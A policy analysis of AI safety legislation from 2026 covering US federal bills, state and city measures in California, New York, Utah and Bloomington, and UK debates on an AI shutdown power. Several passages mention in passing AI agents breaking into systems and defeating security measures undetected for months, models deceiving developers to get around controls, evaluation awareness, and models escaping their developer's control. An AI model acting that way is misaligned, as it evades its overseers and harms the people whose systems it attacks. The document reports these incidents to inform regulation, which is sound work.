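As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling on state regulation of the subjects it covers. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This has lost it support among Democrats and some safety campaigners. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not yet the text, of a revised version that would "create a federal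 floor" by overriding only weaker state laws. Lieu also says he would reject a ceiling, and is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set its own floor.

Companies want a federal ceiling because it would give them one set of rules. A developer can't practically train a separate model for each state, so under a federal floor it would have to meet the strictest state's standard everywhere and sometimes reconcile standards that differ in kind. An official would also have to decide which state laws are weaker than the federal one. For example, a state law requiring a narrow audit every six months might be stricter or weaker than a federal law requiring a broad one every year.

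Supporters of a floor reply that Congress acts slowly, and that a ceiling could lock in a weak rule for years while the technology changed. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. State laws also put pressure on Congress to act, because companies facing many different rules have a reason to want a single federal one. Purser cites the recent wave of state laws as one reason she is optimistic about the next Congress. Overriding the states before agreeing on a federal standard would remove that pressure.

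Congress has previously refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed that December. Those proposals offered little or no federal protection in return, so their defeat is weak evidence that Congress would reject preemption paired with strict federal rules. Lieu said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard".

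Trahan's revision might gain Democratic votes but lose Republican ones, including that of her co-sponsor, Obernolte, because uniform rules are much of what Republicans would get from the bill. One possible compromise is a ceiling that applies only to subjects the federal rules cover and expires after a few years, when Congress would have to renew its standard or return the subject to the states.

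### Amodei's outline

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 4,000-word outline of the law he would like. Under its main terms, as reported by Common Dreams, developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it inside the company. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if the testers found it unsafe. Outside evaluators would work within each company with "employee-like access". Developers would have to meet set safety thresholds before advancing their models. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

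The outline goes further than Warner's bill by covering internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. Amodei also wants states to remain largely free to adopt stronger protections. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wants development to slow enough for safety work to keep up, and said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

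The waiting period would limit how often a company could produce new models, and this limit would matter more as AI research got faster. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build each generation of models, or about two generations a year. A 90-day wait before each new generation would lengthen the cycle to 270 days. If AI later cut the building time to 30 days, the company could produce about 12 generations a year without the rule, three with a 90-day wait, or four with a 60-day wait. Even with either wait, models would arrive faster than the original two generations a year, and each could be a larger advance than the last.

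Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, made a similar objection. He called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. He is right about the waiting periods on their own. The power to block and the safety thresholds could stop a dangerous model whatever the schedule, but only if testers recognised the danger.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so judging models one at a time would let companies carry on as before with official approval. Testers have had difficulty with evaluation awareness, which gives this argument some force. It is more convincing against a law that lets companies release any model that officials have not proved dangerous than against one that requires companies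 to prove their models safe.

Casar wanted a ban instead. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote, before pointing to his bill with Sanders. Both men would let the government stop a model that people cannot control, but they differ about what should happen when nobody can tell whether a model is controllable. Amodei's outline, as reported, would let a developer go ahead unless it missed a threshold or the government blocked the model. Casar's bill would stop advanced development until a new department had written its rules, and would keep superintelligence illegal after that. The choice between them should depend mostly on how well testers can recognise a dangerous model in time, and on how much harm one undetected mistake could do.

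Other critics questioned whether Amodei meant it. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agreed with much of the essay but said that Anthropic's lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm, whereas the essay asks for a broad power to block models and more freedom for states. The contrast is damaging, but it doesn't make the essay's proposals worse as policy. Bullock suggested a fair way to settle the question of motive. Congress could write the law Amodei describes, and Anthropic could then say publicly whether it supports that law.

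### What could pass before and after January

Democrats won both chambers in November, but the new Congress does not sit until 3 January 2027. Until then the outgoing Congress can still pass laws in a lame duck session. Lieu wants it to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which he told Bloomberg Government was "a common sense idea" that could become law before January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November. The job will give him more influence over the House's agenda in January, but until then Republicans decide which bills reach the floor. His bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported.

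Rep. Ted Lieu has kept the bill fairly narrow. His office says he believes that, as written, it would not affect models with published weights. Leaving these models out creates a real gap in the bill's coverage, but it probably makes the bill easier to pass because it spares researchers who share models and the many companies that run them.

Congress has little time left to enact any bill that Trump dislikes. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it. If Congress adjourns within that time and so prevents the bill's return, the bill dies unless he has signed it. A bill that reached Trump after 22 December could therefore die before Congress had a chance to override him.

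The new Congress will have more time, but its Democratic majorities are too small to pass a law alone over his opposition. Wiblin puts them at 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of 435 House seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate, and up to 40 Republican representatives, a little over a fifth of those in the House.

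Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, thinks supermajorities may exist for kill switches, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but not for rules strong enough to slow the race between companies. His first claim is plausible, since a shutdown duty costs companies little and appeals to voters of both parties. But Wiblin cites only "indications" of support, and Kennedy found little support among his fellow Republicans in September. Wiblin expects a bigger shift would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

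Congress could also attach a modest rule to a bill that the president needs. Wiblin suggests using the annual defence bill or a government funding bill to pay for a larger CAISI. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over matters unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him by New Year's Day. The override shows that Republicans will sometimes vote against him to protect a bill they consider essential, but not that they would do so for AI rules alone.

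A law that Trump was willing to sign would need far fewer Republican votes. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March legislative framework. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of those aims requires a shutdown switch or a safety test, so Democrats would have to trade for one, perhaps by accepting some preemption. Writing the September accord into law might be easier, because Trump has already endorsed its contents.

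As of 4 December, Congress had enacted no shutdown law, superintelligence ban or testing requirement. The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas a final law should contain. Any bill not enacted by 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

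## Vetoes and new proposals in US states and cities

State lawmakers have got further than Congress. California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, two years before Kennedy asked the Senate for one. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing unsafe models in 2025. Governors stopped both rules, but California's governor now recommends a stronger shutdown law than the one he vetoed.

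### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California's legislators passed SB 1047 by large majorities, according to Michigan Public (2024), and Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and training computation. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

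Newsom never mentioned the shutdown duty. The veto is therefore not evidence that he thought an off switch unworkable or unwise.

Newsom was right that size is a rough guide to danger. But legislators can extend a law that misses some dangerous models, and leaving the largest models unregulated does nothing about the small ones. The bill also reached somewhat beyond the biggest developers. It covered anyone who spent $10 million or more modifying a covered model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The best defence of his change of mind is that a crude threshold does less harm when the law mostly requires companies to publish documents. However, a weaker law for the same models is more likely to give people a false sense of security.

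His point about use makes sense for a program that screens job applicants, because a regulator can find the employer, but less sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once developers have built such a system, a state can announce limits on its use but cannot enforce them. The 2026 break-ins also happened during tests, before any customer was involved.

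The demand for evidence was more reasonable in 2024 than it would be now. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that it dealt with harms "people are trying to perpetrate today", such as attacks on the power grid. People were trying to cause such harms, but the dispute was over how much the models of the time could help them. Newsom also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, but he did not say what lesser evidence would be enough. He pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. That institute is now CAISI, which has stopped publishing its findings.

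### What California did next

*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) describes SB 53, the 2025 law, as a compromise. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company's promise to hold back a dangerous model can therefore become enforceable. But the company writes the promise and can replace it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

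The law also sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around controls only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

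In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As the governor's office describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to be audited.

On 18 September, two days after Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave state officials 59 days to recommend changes to the safety laws. He asked them to consider auditors based inside the laboratories, a "kill switch" that outsiders would keep testing, and a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the recent ones. The last request suggests that his office also saw the gap in SB 53.

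The resulting report appeared on 18 November. It proposes state safety standards, compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a power to limit recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the proposals, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a decision SB 1047 would have left to the developer. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court.

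The proposals on auditors are more detailed than anything in the federal bills. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories so that they can keep working with them. The report proposes licensing auditors and considering having officials assign them to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Assigning auditors would fix the main weakness of the White House accord, which lets each company pick its own. The report also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund a public computing service. This seems a mistake, because it would make thorough audits more expensive than superficial ones.

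### Evidence, incidents or politics?

Newsom signed the auditing laws only after the break-ins of 2026. Expert advice alone does not explain his change of position, because a panel he had convened concluded in June 2025 that the industry needed independent outside evaluation, according to CalMatters, yet SB 53, which he signed that September, did not require it. His executive order cites AI agents, some undetected for months, that worked together to defeat security measures, and people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons.

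Those incidents provide the evidence he asked for, at least about large developers' ability to contain their own systems, but they don't address his objection about smaller models. Al Bayan writes that the report admits it is hard to disable a model already running on independent outside servers. Small downloadable models are the easiest to run that way. A false sense of security was probably a poor reason to veto SB 1047 in 2024, but if it was a good one, it is also a good reason to reject the new proposals.

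Politics had also changed. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, calls Newsom a presumptive presidential candidate. Two possible rivals, Kamala Harris and Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois, also spoke out on AI in the week of his order. Silicon Valley had opposed SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed both auditing bills, and Axios reported that frontier laboratories were already working towards a kill switch. Supporting one was therefore less politically risky for Newsom than it would have been two years earlier.

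Newsom will probably be out of office before a bill is ready to sign. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, takes over in January. Becerra's promise to put "real shutdown authority into law" is a better sign of the proposal's chances than Newsom's support.

The incidents seem to have made stronger rules defensible, while politics explains why Newsom acted that week and blamed Trump so prominently. This does not make the recommendations wrong, but legislators should not assume that officials proved in 59 days that a shutdown power would work.

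California is meanwhile trying to use existing law. In the week of the report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their models, even without a new statute.

### How New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unsafe releases

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its central rule would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting with little human involvement. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing officials' approval in advance, and the attorney general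 could have sued those that judged unreasonably.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed that rule. The amended act closely resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Spent over $100 million on training computation | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
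| Must withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Highest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |

The amendments kept the short reporting deadline and added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Hochul said that building on California's law would create a common benchmark for the leading technology states. That is a good reason to use the same definitions and forms, but it doesn't explain why the ban on unsafe releases had to be removed. A developer could have obeyed both the ban and SB 53, since California does not require anyone to release a dangerous model.

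A more serious objection is that "unreasonable" is vague. Courts can apply the word to carmakers and surgeons because they have long experience of what careful ones do, but they have less experience with AI developers. Legislators could have dealt with this by letting a regulator publish examples, or by protecting developers that followed an approved testing standard. The original rule also did not treat using a model for development or evaluation as deployment, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's hacking tests, however "unreasonable" was defined.

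Other states have since proposed requirements beyond transparency. Axios reports that an Illinois bill requires an outsider to check every year whether developers follow their own frameworks. A Massachusetts Senate bill requires independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic supports the Massachusetts bill, and OpenAI supports a narrower version. A company can release more than one model in four months, so the bill would work better if it also tied evaluations to releases.

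### Utah's "unfixable" bill

Utah's HB 286, proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work for Google, was milder than any of the mandates discussed so far. It included no shutdown duty, compulsory tests or power to block a model. As Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) explains, companies that trained models using more than 10^26 operations and earned at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

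A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "an unfixable bill". HB 286 then died in the Senate. The timing suggests that the letter contributed to its failure, though state senators may have had other doubts.

"Unfixable" implies that no amendment would have resolved the objection. The administration wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and two months earlier Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But HB 286 would have added little to the patchwork. A developer that already published a safety plan for California could have posted much the same plan for Utah, and the 15-day deadline matched California's. For the same reason, the bill would have added little safety beyond its child protection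 rules, unless California later weakened or lost its own law.

After opposing the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. This is weak evidence of support for the bill, because voters may have chosen him for many reasons, but it shows that a Republican can win a primary after this kind of dispute with a Republican administration.

### Bloomington's veto

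In June 2026 Bloomington's council unanimously opposed research on artificial general intelligence until it was safely aligned with human well-being, according to Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026). That resolution had no legal force, but the ordinance of 4 November was meant to be binding. It passed 7–0, with two of the nine members absent.

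Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed Bloomington's superintelligence ban on 19 November. She could have done so by leaving it unsigned for ten days, but she gave her reasons. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that she feared the ban would discourage researchers and entrepreneurs from investing in the city. She also questioned whether the city had the authority to regulate the technology and how it would find violations. In Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, she said that monitoring private digital activity would be "especially troubling" after the city's recent work against government surveillance. In October the council had voted to ban automatic licence-plate readers and cameras that share footage with outsiders, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington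 City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026).

The surveillance objection is weaker than it sounds. The council had already removed possible fines for users, and the city would not need to look at anyone's computer to act against a company that openly sold a superintelligent system. But the ordinance also forbade deploying one on the premises of "any citizen or business", which would be hard to detect without some kind of inspection. Limiting the ban to sales and public offers would have solved most of the problem.

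A violation would be harder to prove. RedState points out that an officer who saw the application open on a business computer could not tell whether the software behind it broke the law, and that the council had not explained how the city would test a system run by a company in another state. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, told his colleagues that it would cost nothing because it gave the city "complete enforcement discretion". But developers have little reason to obey a law that the city need never enforce. Rollo also hoped the ordinance would help residents obtain court orders against AI companies, but residents, like the city, would have to prove what the system could do.

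On research, Rollo replied that the ban was "emphatically not" aimed at the AI that local businesses and Indiana University use. Thomson, however, was worried about how investors might read the law, whatever its author meant. Neither offered evidence of what investors thought. Fred Cate, the law professor who criticised the ordinance, suggested to Indiana Public Media that the city concentrate on what it controls, such as road cameras and the digital technology it buys. Doing so would make the city better governed, but it would not address the danger that worries Rollo.

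The council could try to override the veto on 2 December. It needed six of its nine votes, and the ordinance had received seven. It was unclear in the following days whether the council had done so. Rollo had said he was optimistic about agreeing on a version that Thomson could sign, so he may prefer rewriting the ordinance to overriding the veto.

### Which objections would survive better drafting

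Newsom objected that the bill targeted the wrong models, a problem legislators can fix by redrafting it. They can add capability tests to the compute threshold, cover smaller models that tests show have dangerous capabilities, or let an agency revise the list of covered models.

The remedy determines how far drafting can solve enforcement problems. An inspector can watch a company operate its off switch and can easily check whether testers received access to a model by a certain date. A state can hire inspectors or license auditors, as California plans to, but Bloomington cannot realistically do either. Even if a state or Congress banned superintelligence, Thomson's question of how officials would identify a violation would remain.

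Any mandate could in principle drive companies away, since every rule imposes some compliance cost, but this concern is weaker when a law applies based on where a company does business rather than where it is located. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, so moving to Texas would not have exempted a company that still wanted Californian customers. In his 2024 veto, Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and his 2026 order gives the same figure, nine months after SB 53 took effect. This may mean that few companies had left, or that nobody had updated the number. SB 53 also requires too little of companies to show how they would react to a shutdown power. Bloomington has more reason to worry, because a company can stop serving a small city without losing much revenue.

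In his veto message, Newsom rejected the argument that AI safety is a purely federal matter, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. After the veto, Wiener complained in a post quoted by Legal Dive that the companies now faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, given the paralysis in Congress.

The federal argument is still good against some state powers. If California orders a San Francisco company to shut down a model completely, customers in the other 49 states lose it too, although their voters had no say. The Supreme Court lets states affect business elsewhere to some extent. In 2023 it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. But that law controls only what people sell in California. A shutdown limited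 to Californian customers would raise fewer legal problems, but it would be almost useless against a model that had escaped its developer's control. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident has no comparable effect on other states, so the argument is much weaker against SB 53, the amended RAISE Act or HB 286.

The federal objection to state AI laws implies that Congress should act instead. But Trump has also dismissed the need for federal guardrails, so when his administration tells Utah to leave AI safety to Washington, companies in practice face no mandate from either.

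## Why the British government refused a shutdown power and a ban

Ministers considered a shutdown power for AI twice in 2026 and turned it down, although a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants. Their party, Labour, had earlier planned to go further than voluntary agreements, promising in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

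### Sobel's amendment in the Commons

In a January 2026 debate on superintelligence, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax asked how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates, he quoted a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech.

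ControlAI then worked with Alex Sobel on his shutdown amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported in May that 11 MPs supported the amendment. Seven were Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

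On 2 June Sobel told MPs that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre, and that most of the public would be surprised to hear it. He said his amendment covered two threats, AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligence in British data centres (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). The amendment dealt much better with cyberattacks, because an emergency had to involve a system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A model still in development would probably not have qualified.

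The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after an American order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who supported Sobel, pointed out that even the Trump administration had felt the need to act against those models. But in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cites the same order as a reason to worry about relying on technology that a foreign government can cut off.

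Sobel said in his speech that he would not push his amendment to a vote (Hansard, 2026), which he would almost certainly have lost. MPs voted on three other proposals that day and defeated one of them by 255 to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then passed the Commons without a shutdown power, and nobody knows how many MPs would have voted for one.

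### Did ministers already have the power?

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Sobel that the bill's power to direct regulated organisations, which covers threats to their own networks, already did much of what Sobel wanted. According to Hansard, he said a direction could require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

That would help if a hospital's own AI software had become dangerous. If an attacker instead rented machines in a British data centre and used a model there to attack hospitals, while the data centre's own systems worked normally, ministers could tell each hospital to protect itself. But on Narayan's description, it is doubtful that they could order the data centre to stop the model. Sobel's amendment would have covered this case, because it also applied when AI in a data centre endangered other important networks.

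Ministers could probably use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Sobel cited as a precedent, to close a data centre in a catastrophe. The Act lets them make temporary regulations when an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law is not enough. But the data centre's staff might never have practised obeying such an order. Sobel wanted operators to have a duty to prepare by installing the necessary equipment, keeping a secure line to ministers and holding regular exercises. This duty was the most useful part of his proposal, and Narayan did not address it.

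Sobel called the costs minimal but gave no figure. For comparison, the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to a speech in the same debate. Suppose the preparations cost £5 million a year and a working switch would halve the damage from a £2 billion attack launched from British machines. The preparations would pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack was above 0.5 per cent a year.

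That calculation leaves out mistaken shutdowns. The data centre running the dangerous model may also store hospital records and process bank payments. Sobel mentioned the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, because it disrupted more than 11,000 appointments. Closing the wrong data centre could do similar harm. The amendment also allowed ministers to stop a single AI system, and a better draft would have required them to try that first.

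### The answer of 11 September

In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled his own version in the Lords. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. That week one Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and another, who stayed, put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10 per cent.

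The government rejected the call for a "kill switch" on Friday 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson said companies had a clear responsibility to develop their products safely and invest in security. The government would take a "long-term, science-led approach" to emerging risks, partly through the AI Security Institute, and the bill would improve the security of essential services and data centres.

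The UK Parliament's list of amendments shows that peers were examining the bill in Grand Committee at the time. Peers do not vote at that stage, so a single objection blocks a change. If ministers oppose an amendment, the peer who proposed it normally withdraws it and decides whether to try again at the next stage, when peers can vote. It is unclear whether Clement-Jones did so.

Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted a power to shut down particular data centres and systems in an emergency. The claim that Britain cannot turn AI off is true, but neither had proposed turning all of it off. The main weakness of their plan is that most frontier models run abroad. Even if a model runs partly in Britain, cloud companies usually keep copies in several countries in case one fails, and the copies abroad would keep the service running after a British shutdown. The power would work against an attacker who rented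 British machines, or a model that ran only in Britain, but these are a small share of the cases people fear.

The point about blocking access is confused because a shutdown is a different measure. Blocking access stops people in Britain from reaching a model, wherever it runs, while a shutdown stops machines in Britain from running it. An attack launched from a London data centre would therefore end there, and even if the attacker could start again in another country, doing so would take time. The fear that strict rules will drive work abroad is a serious objection to a national ban, but few companies would leave Britain to avoid a power that ministers could use only in a catastrophe.

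No British law required a frontier developer to test its models or keep a working off switch, and the companies' safety promises and agreements with the institute were not binding. Ministers therefore could not penalise a company that ignored its "clear responsibility", though the company might have to pay for damage afterwards under ordinary law.

The institute does useful research that officials need to recognise an emergency, but it cannot stop a model or demand access to one. LBC, citing the Financial Times, also reports that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations. If so, ministers were citing the institute as a safeguard while it had no access to one of the models that most needed testing.

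Supporters of the switch exaggerated as well. According to Computer Weekly, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote on X that Britain was "not truly sovereign on AI" if it could not shut down threats on its own soil. But a switch for British data centres would give Britain no control over a model running in Virginia, and it would not have restored Fable 5 to British users in June. Ministers could have made a better case by arguing that the power would seldom help and might do damage if misused.

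The refusal was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Officials said they were still exploring whether the most serious risks needed "further targeted interventions".

### The letter asking for a ban

On the same day, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking him to back Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories ranged from Labour's John McDonnell to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

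The two houses together have roughly 1,450 members, so about one in 20 signed. A larger group of over 125 parliamentarians supports ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, as Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome. Like voters in the polls, British politicians seem more willing to support strict rules than a ban.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Its argument about development elsewhere is much stronger against a ban than against the shutdown power, since a British ban would leave nearly all frontier training unaffected. But the letter had already addressed this objection by asking Burnham to seek an international agreement when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. If Britain cannot solve the problem alone, that is a reason to negotiate. Ministers may doubt that Trump would sign anything, but they could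 still open talks without supporting Sobel's bill, which would commit Britain to a ban before any other country had agreed to one.

Sobel had introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. The Commons set its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for Friday 13 November. The Commons takes bills of this kind in order on a few Fridays a year. If time runs out before it reaches one, a single MP can stop the bill from going forward that day by shouting "object", almost as easily as Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill. The government could have given Sobel's bill some of its own time, but had no reason to, because it opposed the bill.

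### The October amendment

Burnham had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, and in October the minister sounded more willing to regulate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in a speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The government was also looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

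Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might be required only of the victims, meaning the operators of essential services. Such a duty would have given officials no early warning in the Hugging Face case, because only OpenAI could have reported what its agents were doing before the break-in.

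On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry will settle the details. A smaller proposal in June would have sent technical information about AI incidents to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours, but MPs never voted on it.

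Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same amendment as far broader. She writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and impose sanctions on those that refused. The power would work through the bill's rules on critical suppliers. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a supplier and come under the law.

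Smith opposes the clause and may have read it as broadly as possible. If she is right, ministers had partly answered their own objection of 11 September. Britain cannot govern a laboratory in California, but it can set conditions for companies that supply British essential services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would find sanctions hard to ignore because they all have staff and customers in Britain. The power would work badly against the developer of a downloadable model, who might not know that a British energy company was using it.

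Her main worry is that Britain, which depends on American and Chinese models, will get them later if it regulates them. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. This is weak evidence against compulsory testing. Britain did not require testing, so such a rule cannot explain its 7 per cent. The EU has a law on general-purpose models, but its figure is only four percentage points higher, and other European laws may account for part of the difference.

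Smith's objection about scrutiny is stronger. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial changes, and she expected Parliament to have only one real chance to examine it. Later consultation would only partly make up for this, because Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it. Rand Paul had complained about similar haste in the US Senate, but the sponsor of that bill could not also write the detailed rules afterwards.

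The bill's history also suggests that a ministerial refusal need not be final. In June Narayan opposed an amendment from the Conservative Iain Duncan Smith to stop regulators sharing information with countries that do not guarantee fair trials. By October the government itself was restricting such sharing to European partners and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. Ministers could likewise adopt a shutdown power when they choose, using their own wording.

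### A legal basis for the AI Security Institute

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent body, but no such law followed. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer, tabled three cyber bill amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Mondaq links the amendments to the Hugging Face attack and to similar incidents that Anthropic found in its own records.

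Putting the institute on a statutory footing could mean writing its existence and duties into law, so that a minister could not quietly close it or change its purpose. That protection has some value, because the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which, according to Mondaq, no longer exists. But it would not have got the institute access to Mythos 5.1. That would take a second kind of statutory footing, in which Parliament would let the institute demand models and set penalties for developers that refused.

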